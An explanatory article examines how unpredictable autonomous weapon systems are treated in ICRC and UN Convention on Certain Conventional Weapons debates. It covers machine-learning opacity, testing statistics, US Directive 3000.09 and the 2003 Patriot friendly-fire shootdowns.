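# Unpredictability of autonomous weapon systems in ICRC and UN debates

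## What makes an autonomous weapon unpredictable

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after a person activates it. Its sensors scan the surroundings, its software compares the readings with a target profile (a generalised set of sensor signatures, such as the size and speed of an incoming rocket), and a match triggers a strike. UN documents usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) distinguishes them from other weapons by whether a person chooses the specific target. Governments have debated them at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and much of the debate is about how far users can foresee what such a weapon will hit, when and where.

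Some autonomous weapons are already in service. Warships and military bases have air defence systems with autonomous modes for shooting down missiles, rockets and mortar rounds. "Active protection" systems do the same job for tanks at closer range. Some loitering munitions, a cross between a missile and a drone, circle over an area and dive on any radar whose radio signature matches one in their software. In 2017, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the Red Cross definition, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Most of these run on simple rules and need no artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a mine explodes when someone steps on it, without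 anyone deciding that it should.

The ICRC, a neutral humanitarian organisation that works to protect victims of armed conflict and strengthen the law of war, asked states in May 2021 to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. States discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of weapon. Since 2016 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus. Much of the technical analysis comes from SIPRI, an independent institute, and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous, voluntarily funded body within the UN.

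### Why the law depends on foresight

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties may fight an armed conflict. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint SIPRI and ICRC study, sets out the most relevant rules. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

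These duties fall on people, not on the weapon, and people can meet them only if they have some idea of what the weapon will do. How early they need it depends on when an "attack" begins, which lawyers dispute. One view is that it begins when the weapon detects or selects something. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it begins earlier, at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, even before the sensors detect it. Their reading seems better, if only because activation may be the last moment when a person exercises judgment. It also makes the user's task harder, because the legal assessment has to cover every strike that might follow.

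### Predictability, reliability and understandability

Three terms are central to this debate, and people often confuse them. Predictability is how far people can anticipate a system's behaviour and effects in given circumstances of use. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task without failure under stated conditions. Understandability is how far people can grasp how and why a system produces its outputs. These terms reflect an everyday demand that AI should do what people expect, and "for intelligible reasons" (UNIDIR, 2021).

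In September 2020, UNIDIR published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, said there was still "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable at all. Holland Michel separates two meanings: that a system performs as well in the field as it did in testing, and that someone can foresee its individual actions. A system can be predictable in the first sense but not the second. For example, a vehicle recogniser might label 97 of every 100 vehicles correctly both on the test range and in combat, but nobody could say which of the next hundred vehicles it would get wrong, or which vehicle it would come across first and on which road.

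The ICRC distinguishes between knowing the process by which a weapon works (predictability in a narrow sense) and knowing the outcome of using it (predictability in a broad sense). Its 2019 report uses the anti-personnel landmine as an example. A good mine always detonates under a certain weight, so it is reliable and its process is simple to predict. But the person who lays it does not know who will step on it or when, and the consequences for civilians led states to prohibit anti-personnel mines in 1997. An anti-radar loitering munition is unpredictable in the same way. It may always find and hit a radar of the right type, but its user may not know in advance which radar it will hit or who will be nearby.

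An autonomous weapon can behave unpredictably without malfunctioning. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022) that the predictability problem in general covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. This is also why older engineering terms became inadequate. In a 2016 talk, IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wendell Wallach argued that people had needed a definition of predictability only since reliability standards stopped being enough to judge increasingly autonomous machines. He added that predictability is a matter of degree and could in theory be expressed as a probability.

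*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a digest of UNIDIR's research, describes a weapon's predictability and understandability as varying with its surroundings and with the user's capacity to understand the system. A weapon that behaves predictably in one environment may therefore behave unpredictably in another.

### Two weapons to compare

One example of an autonomous weapon is a fixed gun at a military base. Its crew switches it to autonomous mode when rockets are on the way and switches it off a few minutes later. Its software follows a written rule to fire at small, fast objects whose path ends inside the perimeter.

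The other is a loitering weapon that searches a wide area for hours. It carries a camera and a recogniser, which is software that developers trained on many images of military vehicles to label new ones, and it dives on the first match. On most loitering munitions today a person still authorises the strike, but this one needs no authorisation. The example is plausible, as the ICRC's 2021 paper lists loitering weapons with autonomous modes for use against radars "and possibly vehicles".

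### What comes from autonomy

The most basic uncertainty is that the user does not know the specific target, or the time and place of the strike. The gun's crew cannot say which rocket it will engage or at what second, but they know roughly where the rounds will go, that the engagement will be over in minutes, and that little else in that patch of sky looks like a rocket. The user of the loitering weapon is much less certain of the target, time and place. The vehicle it strikes might be parked in an empty field or outside a clinic, and the strike might come ten minutes or four hours after launch.

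This unpredictability does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. If a radar detector that responds to one known signature replaced the camera, the recogniser's mistakes would disappear, but the user still could not say where the weapon would strike.

Circumstances can also change after launch. Boulanin and colleagues stress that this affects even deterministic systems, whose designers have specified in advance that if x happens the system does y. The system's output may be certain, but its consequences still depend on what is around the target at that moment. A house may stop being a military objective because enemy soldiers have stopped using it, or civilians may walk into a street that was empty. The ICRC's 2021 paper gives an example that closely fits the loitering weapon: the enemy has been using a civilian vehicle for military purposes, but stops between the launch and the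 strike. The vehicle's legal status has changed, but a target profile made of sensor signatures cannot reflect this because the vehicle still looks the same.

The user of the loitering weapon has to consider what is likely to change everywhere in the search area, for as long as the search lasts. Ordinary weapons have a narrower version of this problem. People can wander into the path of a long-range missile while it is in the air, but whoever fired it picked a particular target in a particular place and could consider what was likely to change there.

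A short period of operation can make an air defence gun more predictable because the situation has less time to change, but it also leaves people less time to notice if it does. The ICRC's 2019 report notes that air defence systems under human supervision have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

Opponents also try to make a weapon behave in ways its user does not expect. An opponent might fire decoys that match the gun's targeting rule, which would probably waste ammunition. With the loitering weapon, an opponent might move civilian vehicles among military ones or disguise one kind as the other, and the weapon may then strike civilians.

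Experts at a workshop that SIPRI and the ICRC held in Stockholm in June 2019 disagreed about whether technical progress could overcome the difficulties that autonomous weapons raise for IHL. Some thought that designers might one day manage it, while others held that the law requires human judgement in context, however sophisticated the weapon. As for the user's uncertainty at launch, a better sensor gives the weapon more information at the moment of the strike but gives the user no more at the moment of activation. The best reply is that a user may not need to know which tank the weapon will hit, so long as they can be confident that it will hit only tanks and only away from civilians. The legal dispute is largely about whether this general kind of foresight is enough.

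### What machine learning adds

Nearly everything so far would apply to a weapon with 1980s electronics. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that neither policymakers nor machine learning researchers clearly distinguish conventional autonomous weapons from AI-powered ones. The distinction matters for unpredictability because a learned recogniser makes the process inside the weapon uncertain as well.

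A learned model works best on data similar to its training data, but war also produces other kinds. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, UNIDIR's study of data problems in military autonomous systems, starts from the requirement that the data a system collects must be complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it. Spazian and colleagues list the most common failures as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and a mismatch between development and deployment. The loitering weapon might encounter, respectively, a lorry half hidden by a wall, dust on its lens, a plywood decoy tank, and winter in a landscape its developers photographed only in summer. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, similarly warn that a system approved for the desert cannot simply be used in snow. They add that relevant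 military data are often scarce.

Recognition algorithms can make strange errors. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video in which a sensor company's executive presented an algorithm that could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Such systems can also be easy to deceive. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph.

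Self-driving cars are probably the best civilian evidence, because they have to recognise objects on open roads, among other people. Cummings (2026) reports that in half of their crashes another vehicle hits them from behind, compared with around 30% for human drivers, and attributes this to possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist. The crash figures are indirect evidence, since a car might be hit from behind for other reasons. Shadows or low sun may cause the false detections, but nobody knows for certain, even though the civilian industry can study its failures in peacetime. That should worry weapons designers.

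Holland Michel calls such failures "known unknowns", meaning that people can be sure they will happen but cannot say what they will be. If a trial shows that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for it. But if an infrared sensor reads a cluster of radiators as a group of people, and no trial included radiators, the first sign of the problem may come after the shooting. When UNIDIR (2021) announced the study, Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That seems about right for the loitering weapon. It is a little strong for the gun, whose radar can also return bad data but whose rule allows only a few responses to it. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to blame anyone for a failure that nobody could specifically anticipate, even though the fact that all autonomous systems fail is itself a reason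 to anticipate harm.

A long search over a wide area makes a weapon less predictable because it gives the weapon more chances to mistake a harmless object for a target. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a recogniser makes this mistake once in every 1,000 sightings and that its errors are independent. If the loitering weapon passes over 2,000 civilian vehicles before it meets a real target, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. If the gun uses the same recogniser and sees ten harmless objects in its few minutes of operation, the chance is about 1%. Real errors tend to cluster, since bad light spoils many images at once, but the risk still rises with the number of harmless objects the weapon sees. A more accurate recogniser lowers the risk considerably, though longer searches and busier roads offset some of that gain.

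Opacity is a separate source of unpredictability. An engineer can read the gun's rule and work out what it implies for an untested case. A deep neural network has no such rule to read. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical weights, and people cannot follow how these lead to a given output. Engineers call this the black-box problem. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) reviews attempts to get round it. One is to train a simple surrogate model, such as a short decision tree, on the black box's predictions and then study the surrogate. But the surrogate only approximates the original, and Marijan cites scholars who call the result an "ersatz understanding".

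When a system is opaque, people cannot reason from the cases they have tested to the ones they haven't. Even if the loitering weapon performed well against 40 types of vehicle on the range, its user cannot tell from the weights how it will classify a school bus with a roof rack. If it strikes the bus, the same opacity makes it hard to explain why. An opaque recogniser may still behave very consistently, however, and a landmine can have effects that nobody foresees even though everyone understands how it works.

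Some designs would also let the weapon keep learning after activation, so that its criteria for selecting targets change with what it encounters. Boulanin and colleagues report that people have called such weapons "unpredictable by design". The gun does not learn, and the loitering weapon need not learn after activation either, because developers can freeze its model before deployment. This is the only source of unpredictability on this list that a designer can leave out. A slower form of change is harder to avoid. When developers retrain the recogniser on new data between missions, the weapon is no longer exactly the one that passed its trials.

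### Several systems at once

Weapons seldom work alone, and even an automated gun system combines a radar, a computer and a gun. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that when engineers build AI components into larger "systems of systems", interactions between the parts can cause new kinds of failure, even if each part works well by itself. Spazian and colleagues describe feedback loops within and between systems, especially in swarms, and think them more likely where machine learning is involved. If a dozen loitering weapons share what they detect, one weapon's false detection can draw in the other eleven. In the worst case, rival systems react to each other faster than any commander can intervene. Persi Paoli and colleagues call this scenario, known as "flash wars", perverse yet plausible.

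Autonomy is enough to produce such loops, since two systems following fixed rules can trigger each other's responses. Learned models make the loops harder to work out in advance. Weapons can also fail together without communicating. Corvinak's *Lethal autonomy machine learning operation and predictability* (2025) notes that mass-produced weapons in a series share virtually identical hardware and software, so they have the same errors. One human gunner may correctly judge a vehicle that another misjudges, but if a recogniser misjudges vehicles with a certain roof rack in a certain light, every copy of it will do the same.

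## The Red Cross case for banning unpredictable weapons

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011, and since 2015 it has urged states to agree on limits. For years it left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. In August 2019 the ICRC submitted its report on autonomy to the GGE as a working paper. The ICRC argued that commanders need predictability and reliability to comply with IHL and to keep command of their own forces. It also doubted that anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully outside very narrow tasks and simple surroundings. In the paper, it called for limits on autonomy but did not propose a ban.

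On 12 May 2021, ICRC president Peter Maurer called for new legally binding rules on autonomous weapons in a speech titled *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. The ICRC recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defined as those "designed or used" in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate all others by limiting their targets, restricting where, when and for how long people use them, and requiring human supervision.

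Read naturally, the first recommendation would ban any weapon that fails even one of its three requirements. A weapon whose effects users could predict very well would still be banned if nobody could explain those effects.

### From unpredictable to indiscriminate

IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a particular military target, or if nobody can keep its effects within legal limits. The ICRC argues that an unpredictable autonomous weapon is indiscriminate.

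The argument starts from the point that IHL binds people, not weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal analysis the ICRC first published in October 2025, argues that a human always decides to launch an autonomous weapon. This is a reply to some supporters of autonomous weapons, who describe the weapons as making decisions.

In its March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the ICRC argues from the wording of the rules on attacks that people who use a weapon must be able to foresee its effects. An attacker has to direct the attack at a military objective, limit its effects, and anticipate both the civilian harm and the military advantage. The ICRC concludes that a person must control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, but does not conclude that a person must control the weapon at every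 moment.

To control a weapon's effects, the user must know what will trigger it. If the user of the loitering weapon cannot tell whether a school bus would match its target profile, they cannot know whether it will strike soldiers or children. Launching it over a town is then, in the ICRC's phrase, "tantamount to blind firing".

Opacity also hinders legal review before an attack and investigation afterward. A lawyer reviewing a new weapon cannot judge whether its normal use would be lawful without being able to anticipate how it will operate. After an unlawful strike, investigators need to know why the weapon hit that person or object before they can hold anyone responsible. The ICRC concludes that a weapon is inherently indiscriminate if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects in normal use.

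It is hard to fault the ICRC's argument that users cannot direct a weapon's force if they do not know what will trigger it. Its argument about opacity is weaker. Investigators' inability to explain a strike is a serious defect, but it does not show that the user could not direct the weapon. An opaque recognition system might still respond only to tanks. The ICRC links opacity to unpredictability by claiming that people struggle to predict what they cannot understand, but critics dispute this empirical claim.

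### How much foresight is enough

The ICRC finds some unpredictability in every autonomous weapon, because the weapon's surroundings trigger the strike. Its proposed ban covers weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently" predicted, and without that word it would cover all autonomous weapons, including guns that defend bases against rockets. The 2021 position did not define the threshold, and the ICRC said it looked forward to working out with states what the ban would cover.

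In its 2024 submission, the ICRC dropped the word "sufficiently" and proposed a more specific, two-part test. First, a user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in normal or expected circumstances, and in particular what will trigger it. Second, the user must be able to predict and limit its effects as IHL requires. In the accompanying explanation, the ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty".

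This version is easier to apply. The gun passes both parts. An anti-personnel landmine passes the first, since everyone knows weight sets it off, but fails the second if the person who lays it cannot control who will walk there. A loitering munition that homes in on one type of radar passes the first part, and whether it passes the second depends on what is near the radars. The loitering weapon with a camera may fail the first part, because its user does not know which civilian vehicles it would mistake for military ones.

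The radar example also shows why the ban covers weapons "designed or used" in an unpredictable way. IHL has separate rules against indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. The rule on weapons concerns whether a weapon's design allows people to use it lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances. A commander can break the rule on attacks even with a lawful weapon, because that rule applies to each particular attack. The ICRC's 2025 analysis gives the example of a weapon that targets a type of troop carrier. Switching it on is an indiscriminate attack if the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or does not know what else might trigger it.

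The ICRC is less consistent about machine learning. In its legal analysis, it concludes that weapons that keep learning after an attack begins would probably be indiscriminate by nature, as would complex swarms whose behaviour engineers can describe only in probabilities. In its closing recommendations, however, it lists any weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, which would include recognition systems that stopped learning before deployment. The narrower claim has better support, since a system that has stopped learning is at least the same one that people tested.

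How much a user must foresee also depends on what counts as one attack, which lawyers dispute. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack and, like Boulanin and colleagues, holds that the attack begins when the user activates the weapon. It cites SIPRI's June 2021 report on autonomous weapons and IHL, and the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several rules about attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. On this view, each possible strike must be lawful by itself, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes after launch.

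If the whole mission were a single attack, the user might need to estimate only its total harm and total advantage. That would be much easier, because people can often estimate the combined result of many strikes better than the result of any one. In a related dispute about proportionality that predates autonomous weapons, ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that military advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for coordinated strikes. If a commander sends loitering weapons against radars as part of an assault on an air defence system, the value of each strike can include its contribution to the assault. But the ICRC insists that an attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and that unrelated strikes need separate assessments. Strikes made during a long search for any vehicle that fits the profile would probably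 count as unrelated and need separate assessments.

### Whether a new ban is needed

States disagree about what existing IHL requires of autonomous weapons, and a treaty banning unpredictable ones would record a common answer. The ban may overlap with existing law, since IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC agrees that it rules out some autonomous weapons, and says that rigorous legal reviews should already lead states to many of the limits the ICRC proposes.

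The ICRC's main precedent is landmines. The general rule against indiscriminate weapons did not settle how armies could use mines, so states adopted specific restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996 with requirements such as fencing and monitoring. In 1997 most states decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the Geneva talks, quotes the ICRC making a similar point to the GGE in 2026, that the text should go beyond restating the law by clarifying how existing rules apply and adding specific measures.

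This reply works only if the new wording is clearer than the old. "Sufficiently" is little clearer to a military lawyer than "indiscriminate". The 2024 question about what will trigger the weapon is better, because engineers can try to answer it. The ICRC also faces a trade-off, because a ban that merely spells out existing law should be easy to justify but will change little, while one that goes further, for example by making explanation a requirement in its own right, needs a justification beyond the existing rule.

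### Ordinary weapons are uncertain too

Artillery shells scatter around the point the gunner aims at, and circumstances can change while a missile is in the air. The law permits these weapons, so it cannot require certainty. The ICRC responds that the difficulties of applying the law are smaller or do not arise when a person chooses a specific target, time and place. A gunner who expects shells to land within 100 metres of a depot can check what is in that area. The user of a loitering weapon would have to check the whole area it searches.

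This is a difference of degree, and ordinary weapons are not always more predictable. The automated gun at the base is more predictable than an artillery barrage against a hillside that the gunners can barely see. Gunners work with probable errors, just as engineers describe a swarm's behaviour in probabilities, so the use of probabilities cannot be decisive. It matters more what the probabilities are about. A commander can draw the likely spread of shells on a map, but cannot do the same for the kinds of object that a recogniser might mistake for a tank. The objection therefore defeats any argument that autonomous weapons are unlawful just because they are uncertain, but it is much weaker against a ban based on the degree and kind of uncertainty.

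### Prediction without explanation

The demand for explanation is the most contested part of the ICRC's test. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers need to know when a weapon will work, and that knowing why adds little. Many autonomous weapons in service, such as missiles that home in on radar, contain no AI to explain. When an opaque weapon searches for targets on its own, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. An explanation given before launch could only list the factors that might matter in the situations the weapon might encounter, and Wood thinks such a list would be either too long to use or too incomplete to rely on.

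Explanations can also mislead people who supervise a weapon. Wood cites an image classifier that highlighted the parts of a dog photograph it had relied on. The highlights supporting the label "Siberian husky" looked much the same as those supporting "transverse flute". An operator with seconds to decide could easily mistake such highlights for a good reason to fire.

Wood prefers to compare an opaque weapon to a combat dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but its handler can tell when it is likely to misbehave, and can do so better than an animal psychologist who can explain dogs in general. Wood therefore argues that each AI weapon, or small group of linked weapons, should have a dedicated handler who has trained with it.

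The comparison suits a robot that works beside its handler better than it suits the loitering weapon. A handler can watch a dog and call it back, but the weapon may be far away and out of contact. A software update could also suddenly make much of the handler's experience out of date. Wood leaves aside weapons that keep learning in the field, and assumes that developers act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false alarms even if that means missing targets.

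Wood and the ICRC disagree less than it first appears. Wood grants that explanations help designers, and engineers who investigate mistakes. Weapons reviewers and war crimes investigators have similar needs. The ICRC mostly asks that users know how the weapon works, including what its sensors measure and what could fool them. It compares this with knowing whether a guided bomb steers by laser or by GPS, because smoke can block a laser and false signals can mislead a GPS receiver. A user can know these things without an explanation of every output.

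Test results might also make up for a lack of explanation. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, worries that a system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. Still, he expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests that they set a threshold for each use. On a scale of zero to ten, a system involved in a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten, and systems for most other uses of force might need a high score.

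Under Boothby's scheme, testers would need a complete list of the things that can make a system perform badly. If Holland Michel is right that some failures are unforeseeable, nobody can write that list. Testers could still measure how often a weapon fails in particular conditions, which may be enough if its users keep to those conditions.

Explaining how a weapon identifies targets therefore seems more useful as evidence of predictability than as a separate duty for the person who launches it. The rule against indiscriminate weapons concerns directing force and limiting its effects, and a user might manage both without knowing why the recogniser identified a particular target. But test results for an opaque weapon are a poor guide to how it will behave in untested conditions, so its use needs tighter limits.

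### Fewer mistakes than people

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons will comply with IHL better than people do. The ICRC's 2021 paper rejects this comparison because people use autonomous weapons too. It instead compares people who attack targets they have chosen with people who use autonomous weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen, and it holds that autonomy makes it even harder to foresee and limit harm.

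The ICRC is right to change the comparison, but its answer is partly a claim about results that could be wrong in some settings. A well-tested autonomous munition might harm fewer civilians than an artillery barrage against the same column of tanks. The duty to take precautions could then be a reason to choose the autonomous weapon. The ICRC says that this duty may sometimes require a commander to choose a different weapon, though its example is a weapon that gives people a chance to intervene.

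The objection gives little support to the case for unpredictable weapons, however, because anyone who claims that a weapon will make fewer mistakes than soldiers is making a prediction and needs grounds for it. Boothby adds that people can identify, understand and learn from human errors, but with AI they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all.

### The ICRC's wording in 2026

The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly appealed for a treaty on 25 August 2026. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the treaty should ban weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, "either by design or during use". Al-Monitor (2026) similarly quotes a description of weapons whose operators "cannot adequately predict, anticipate the effects", and neither description mentions explanation.

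The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the same month, still includes explanation, but now separately from the ban. It endorses a paragraph in the GGE's draft report that bans the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, and another that requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It asks states to keep both paragraphs and says that together they put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Its two proposed additions concern weapons that target people and the kinds of object that autonomous weapons may attack.

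This arrangement fits the legal argument better than the 2021 test did, because the ban now depends on what the user can foresee and limit. It is also narrower. In 2024 the ICRC wanted to prohibit the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of unpredictable weapons, while the paragraph it endorsed in 2026 concerns their use. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for starting negotiations, and said a treaty would need further prohibitions and restrictions.

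In the headline of its 18 November statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The 2024 submission had already made human control over a weapon's effects the guiding principle for a treaty, and the ban on unpredictable weapons was one way to secure that control.

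## How far testing and limits on use can help

A commander who has never used a weapon in combat has to rely on evidence that other people have gathered, mostly through testing. Engineers check whether the hardware and software meet the written specification (verification) and whether the weapon does what its users need (validation). The loitering weapon could pass verification but fail validation if its specification didn't mention school buses.

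Simulation lets testers run thousands of engagements cheaply, including ones too dangerous to stage, but a simulated town contains only what its programmers put there. Field trials use real sensors in real weather, but testers can run far fewer of them. Boulanin and colleagues add user trials, in which operators try out the weapon. These can show where a form of human control that looked adequate on paper fails in practice, for example because operators lose concentration or misunderstand what the system is doing.

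Lawyers then use the results in a legal review, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of its parties. They determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues want lawyers involved earlier, while engineers are still designing the weapon. If a review finds that an operator must be able to intervene, the weapon needs an interface for doing so, which is hard to add at the end of development.

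### The American rules

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets out how the American military should test and approve these weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a new update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since, so the 2023 requirements are probably still in force.

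Under these requirements, tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises when parts of a system interact. If a weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input.

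A US Department of Defense directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with a legal review each time. The loitering weapon would need their approval. The gun would not, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects rather than people. It would still need testing and legal review. The directive does not cover mines.

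If the software changes after the initial operational trials, testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features and must study any new operating state it creates. The weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that its earlier approval no longer covers it. Somebody has to judge whether retraining the recogniser on a few thousand new images requires such a review.

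These are serious requirements, but outsiders cannot tell how strict they are in practice. The directive requires the risk of unintended engagements to be at "acceptable levels" but gives no number, although it makes one official responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds are set. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Congress has since legislated on the notification of waivers, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises the provision.

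In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would have to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

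### What 300 clean trials prove

If a weapon never fails in 300 independent trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of no failures would be less than 5%.

The real failure rate may be far lower, but the trials cannot rule out 1%, or about ten failures in 1,000 engagements. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure. If the gun misses a rocket, the base is no worse off than it would be without the gun, but if the loitering weapon strikes a bus, it kills people who would otherwise have lived.

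When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Showing that a weapon fails at most once in 1,000 engagements takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure in the original 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

What testers count as a trial also matters. The recogniser in the earlier example mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a target. If testers showed it 300 civilian vehicles, it would have about a 74% chance of making no mistakes (0.999^300). So a recogniser that would probably cause a wrongful strike during a long search would probably get a perfect score in the test.

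It is also hard to make test results independent. If testers fly the weapon past the same ten lorries 30 times on a clear day, they get 300 results but learn little more about lorries than they would from ten results. Engineers can generalise more easily from trials of the gun, because they can combine the results with the written rule and the physics of a rocket's flight.

### When the 1% limit stops applying

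The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of future engagements, which is seldom true in war. Suppose that 5% of real engagements happen in conditions not covered by the trials, such as snow or smoke. In the worst case, the weapon fails in all of them, and the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises from 1% to about 6%.

Testers can add the missing conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three levels of light make 60 combinations, and 300 trials of each would mean 18,000 trials. Engineers can run fewer if they have good reason to think that the recogniser will perform similarly in some combinations, but they often lack such a reason when the recogniser is opaque.

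Civilian research shows how far performance can drop. In 2019 researchers at MIT and IBM released ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects at unusual angles and in unexpected places, such as a chair lying on its side. Image-recognition software that did well on a standard set of photographs lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on these. Larger models trained on much more varied pictures have since closed much of the gap. The experiment did not involve military vehicles, infrared sensors or anyone trying to fool the software, so it does not show how often a fielded weapon fails. It does show that a good score on familiar images can hide a serious weakness, and the later improvement depended on varied training data, which militaries often lack.

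Even an accurate failure rate can stop applying once an opponent adapts. A 1% rate is an average over the situations that testers tried. If an opponent discovers that a certain paint pattern defeats the weapon's target recognition, they can paint all their vehicles that way, and the weapon will fail against nearly all of them. The Pentagon's requirement to test against adaptive opponents helps with the tricks that testers think of, but opponents will have longer to look for others and may capture a weapon to practise on.

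Updates cause a different problem, because the 300 clean trials tested the old model. Retraining the recogniser to handle snow may change how it classifies buses. Testers can rerun recorded images through the retrained model in an afternoon, which is worthwhile but mostly checks that it still handles old situations. A military needs to update its software quickly when opponents adapt, and every quick update leaves less time for field trials. The Department of Defense requires both rapid reprogramming and appropriate retesting, but does not specify how many trials are enough.

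### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard. The Patriot was an established system with human operators and no modern machine learning.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was operating on its own because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. Its crew, who had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms, had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

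An inquiry by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot system's largely automatic operating protocol and the training of operators to trust the software. It also pointed to the scale of the deployment, which involved about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition sorties. This created millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone.

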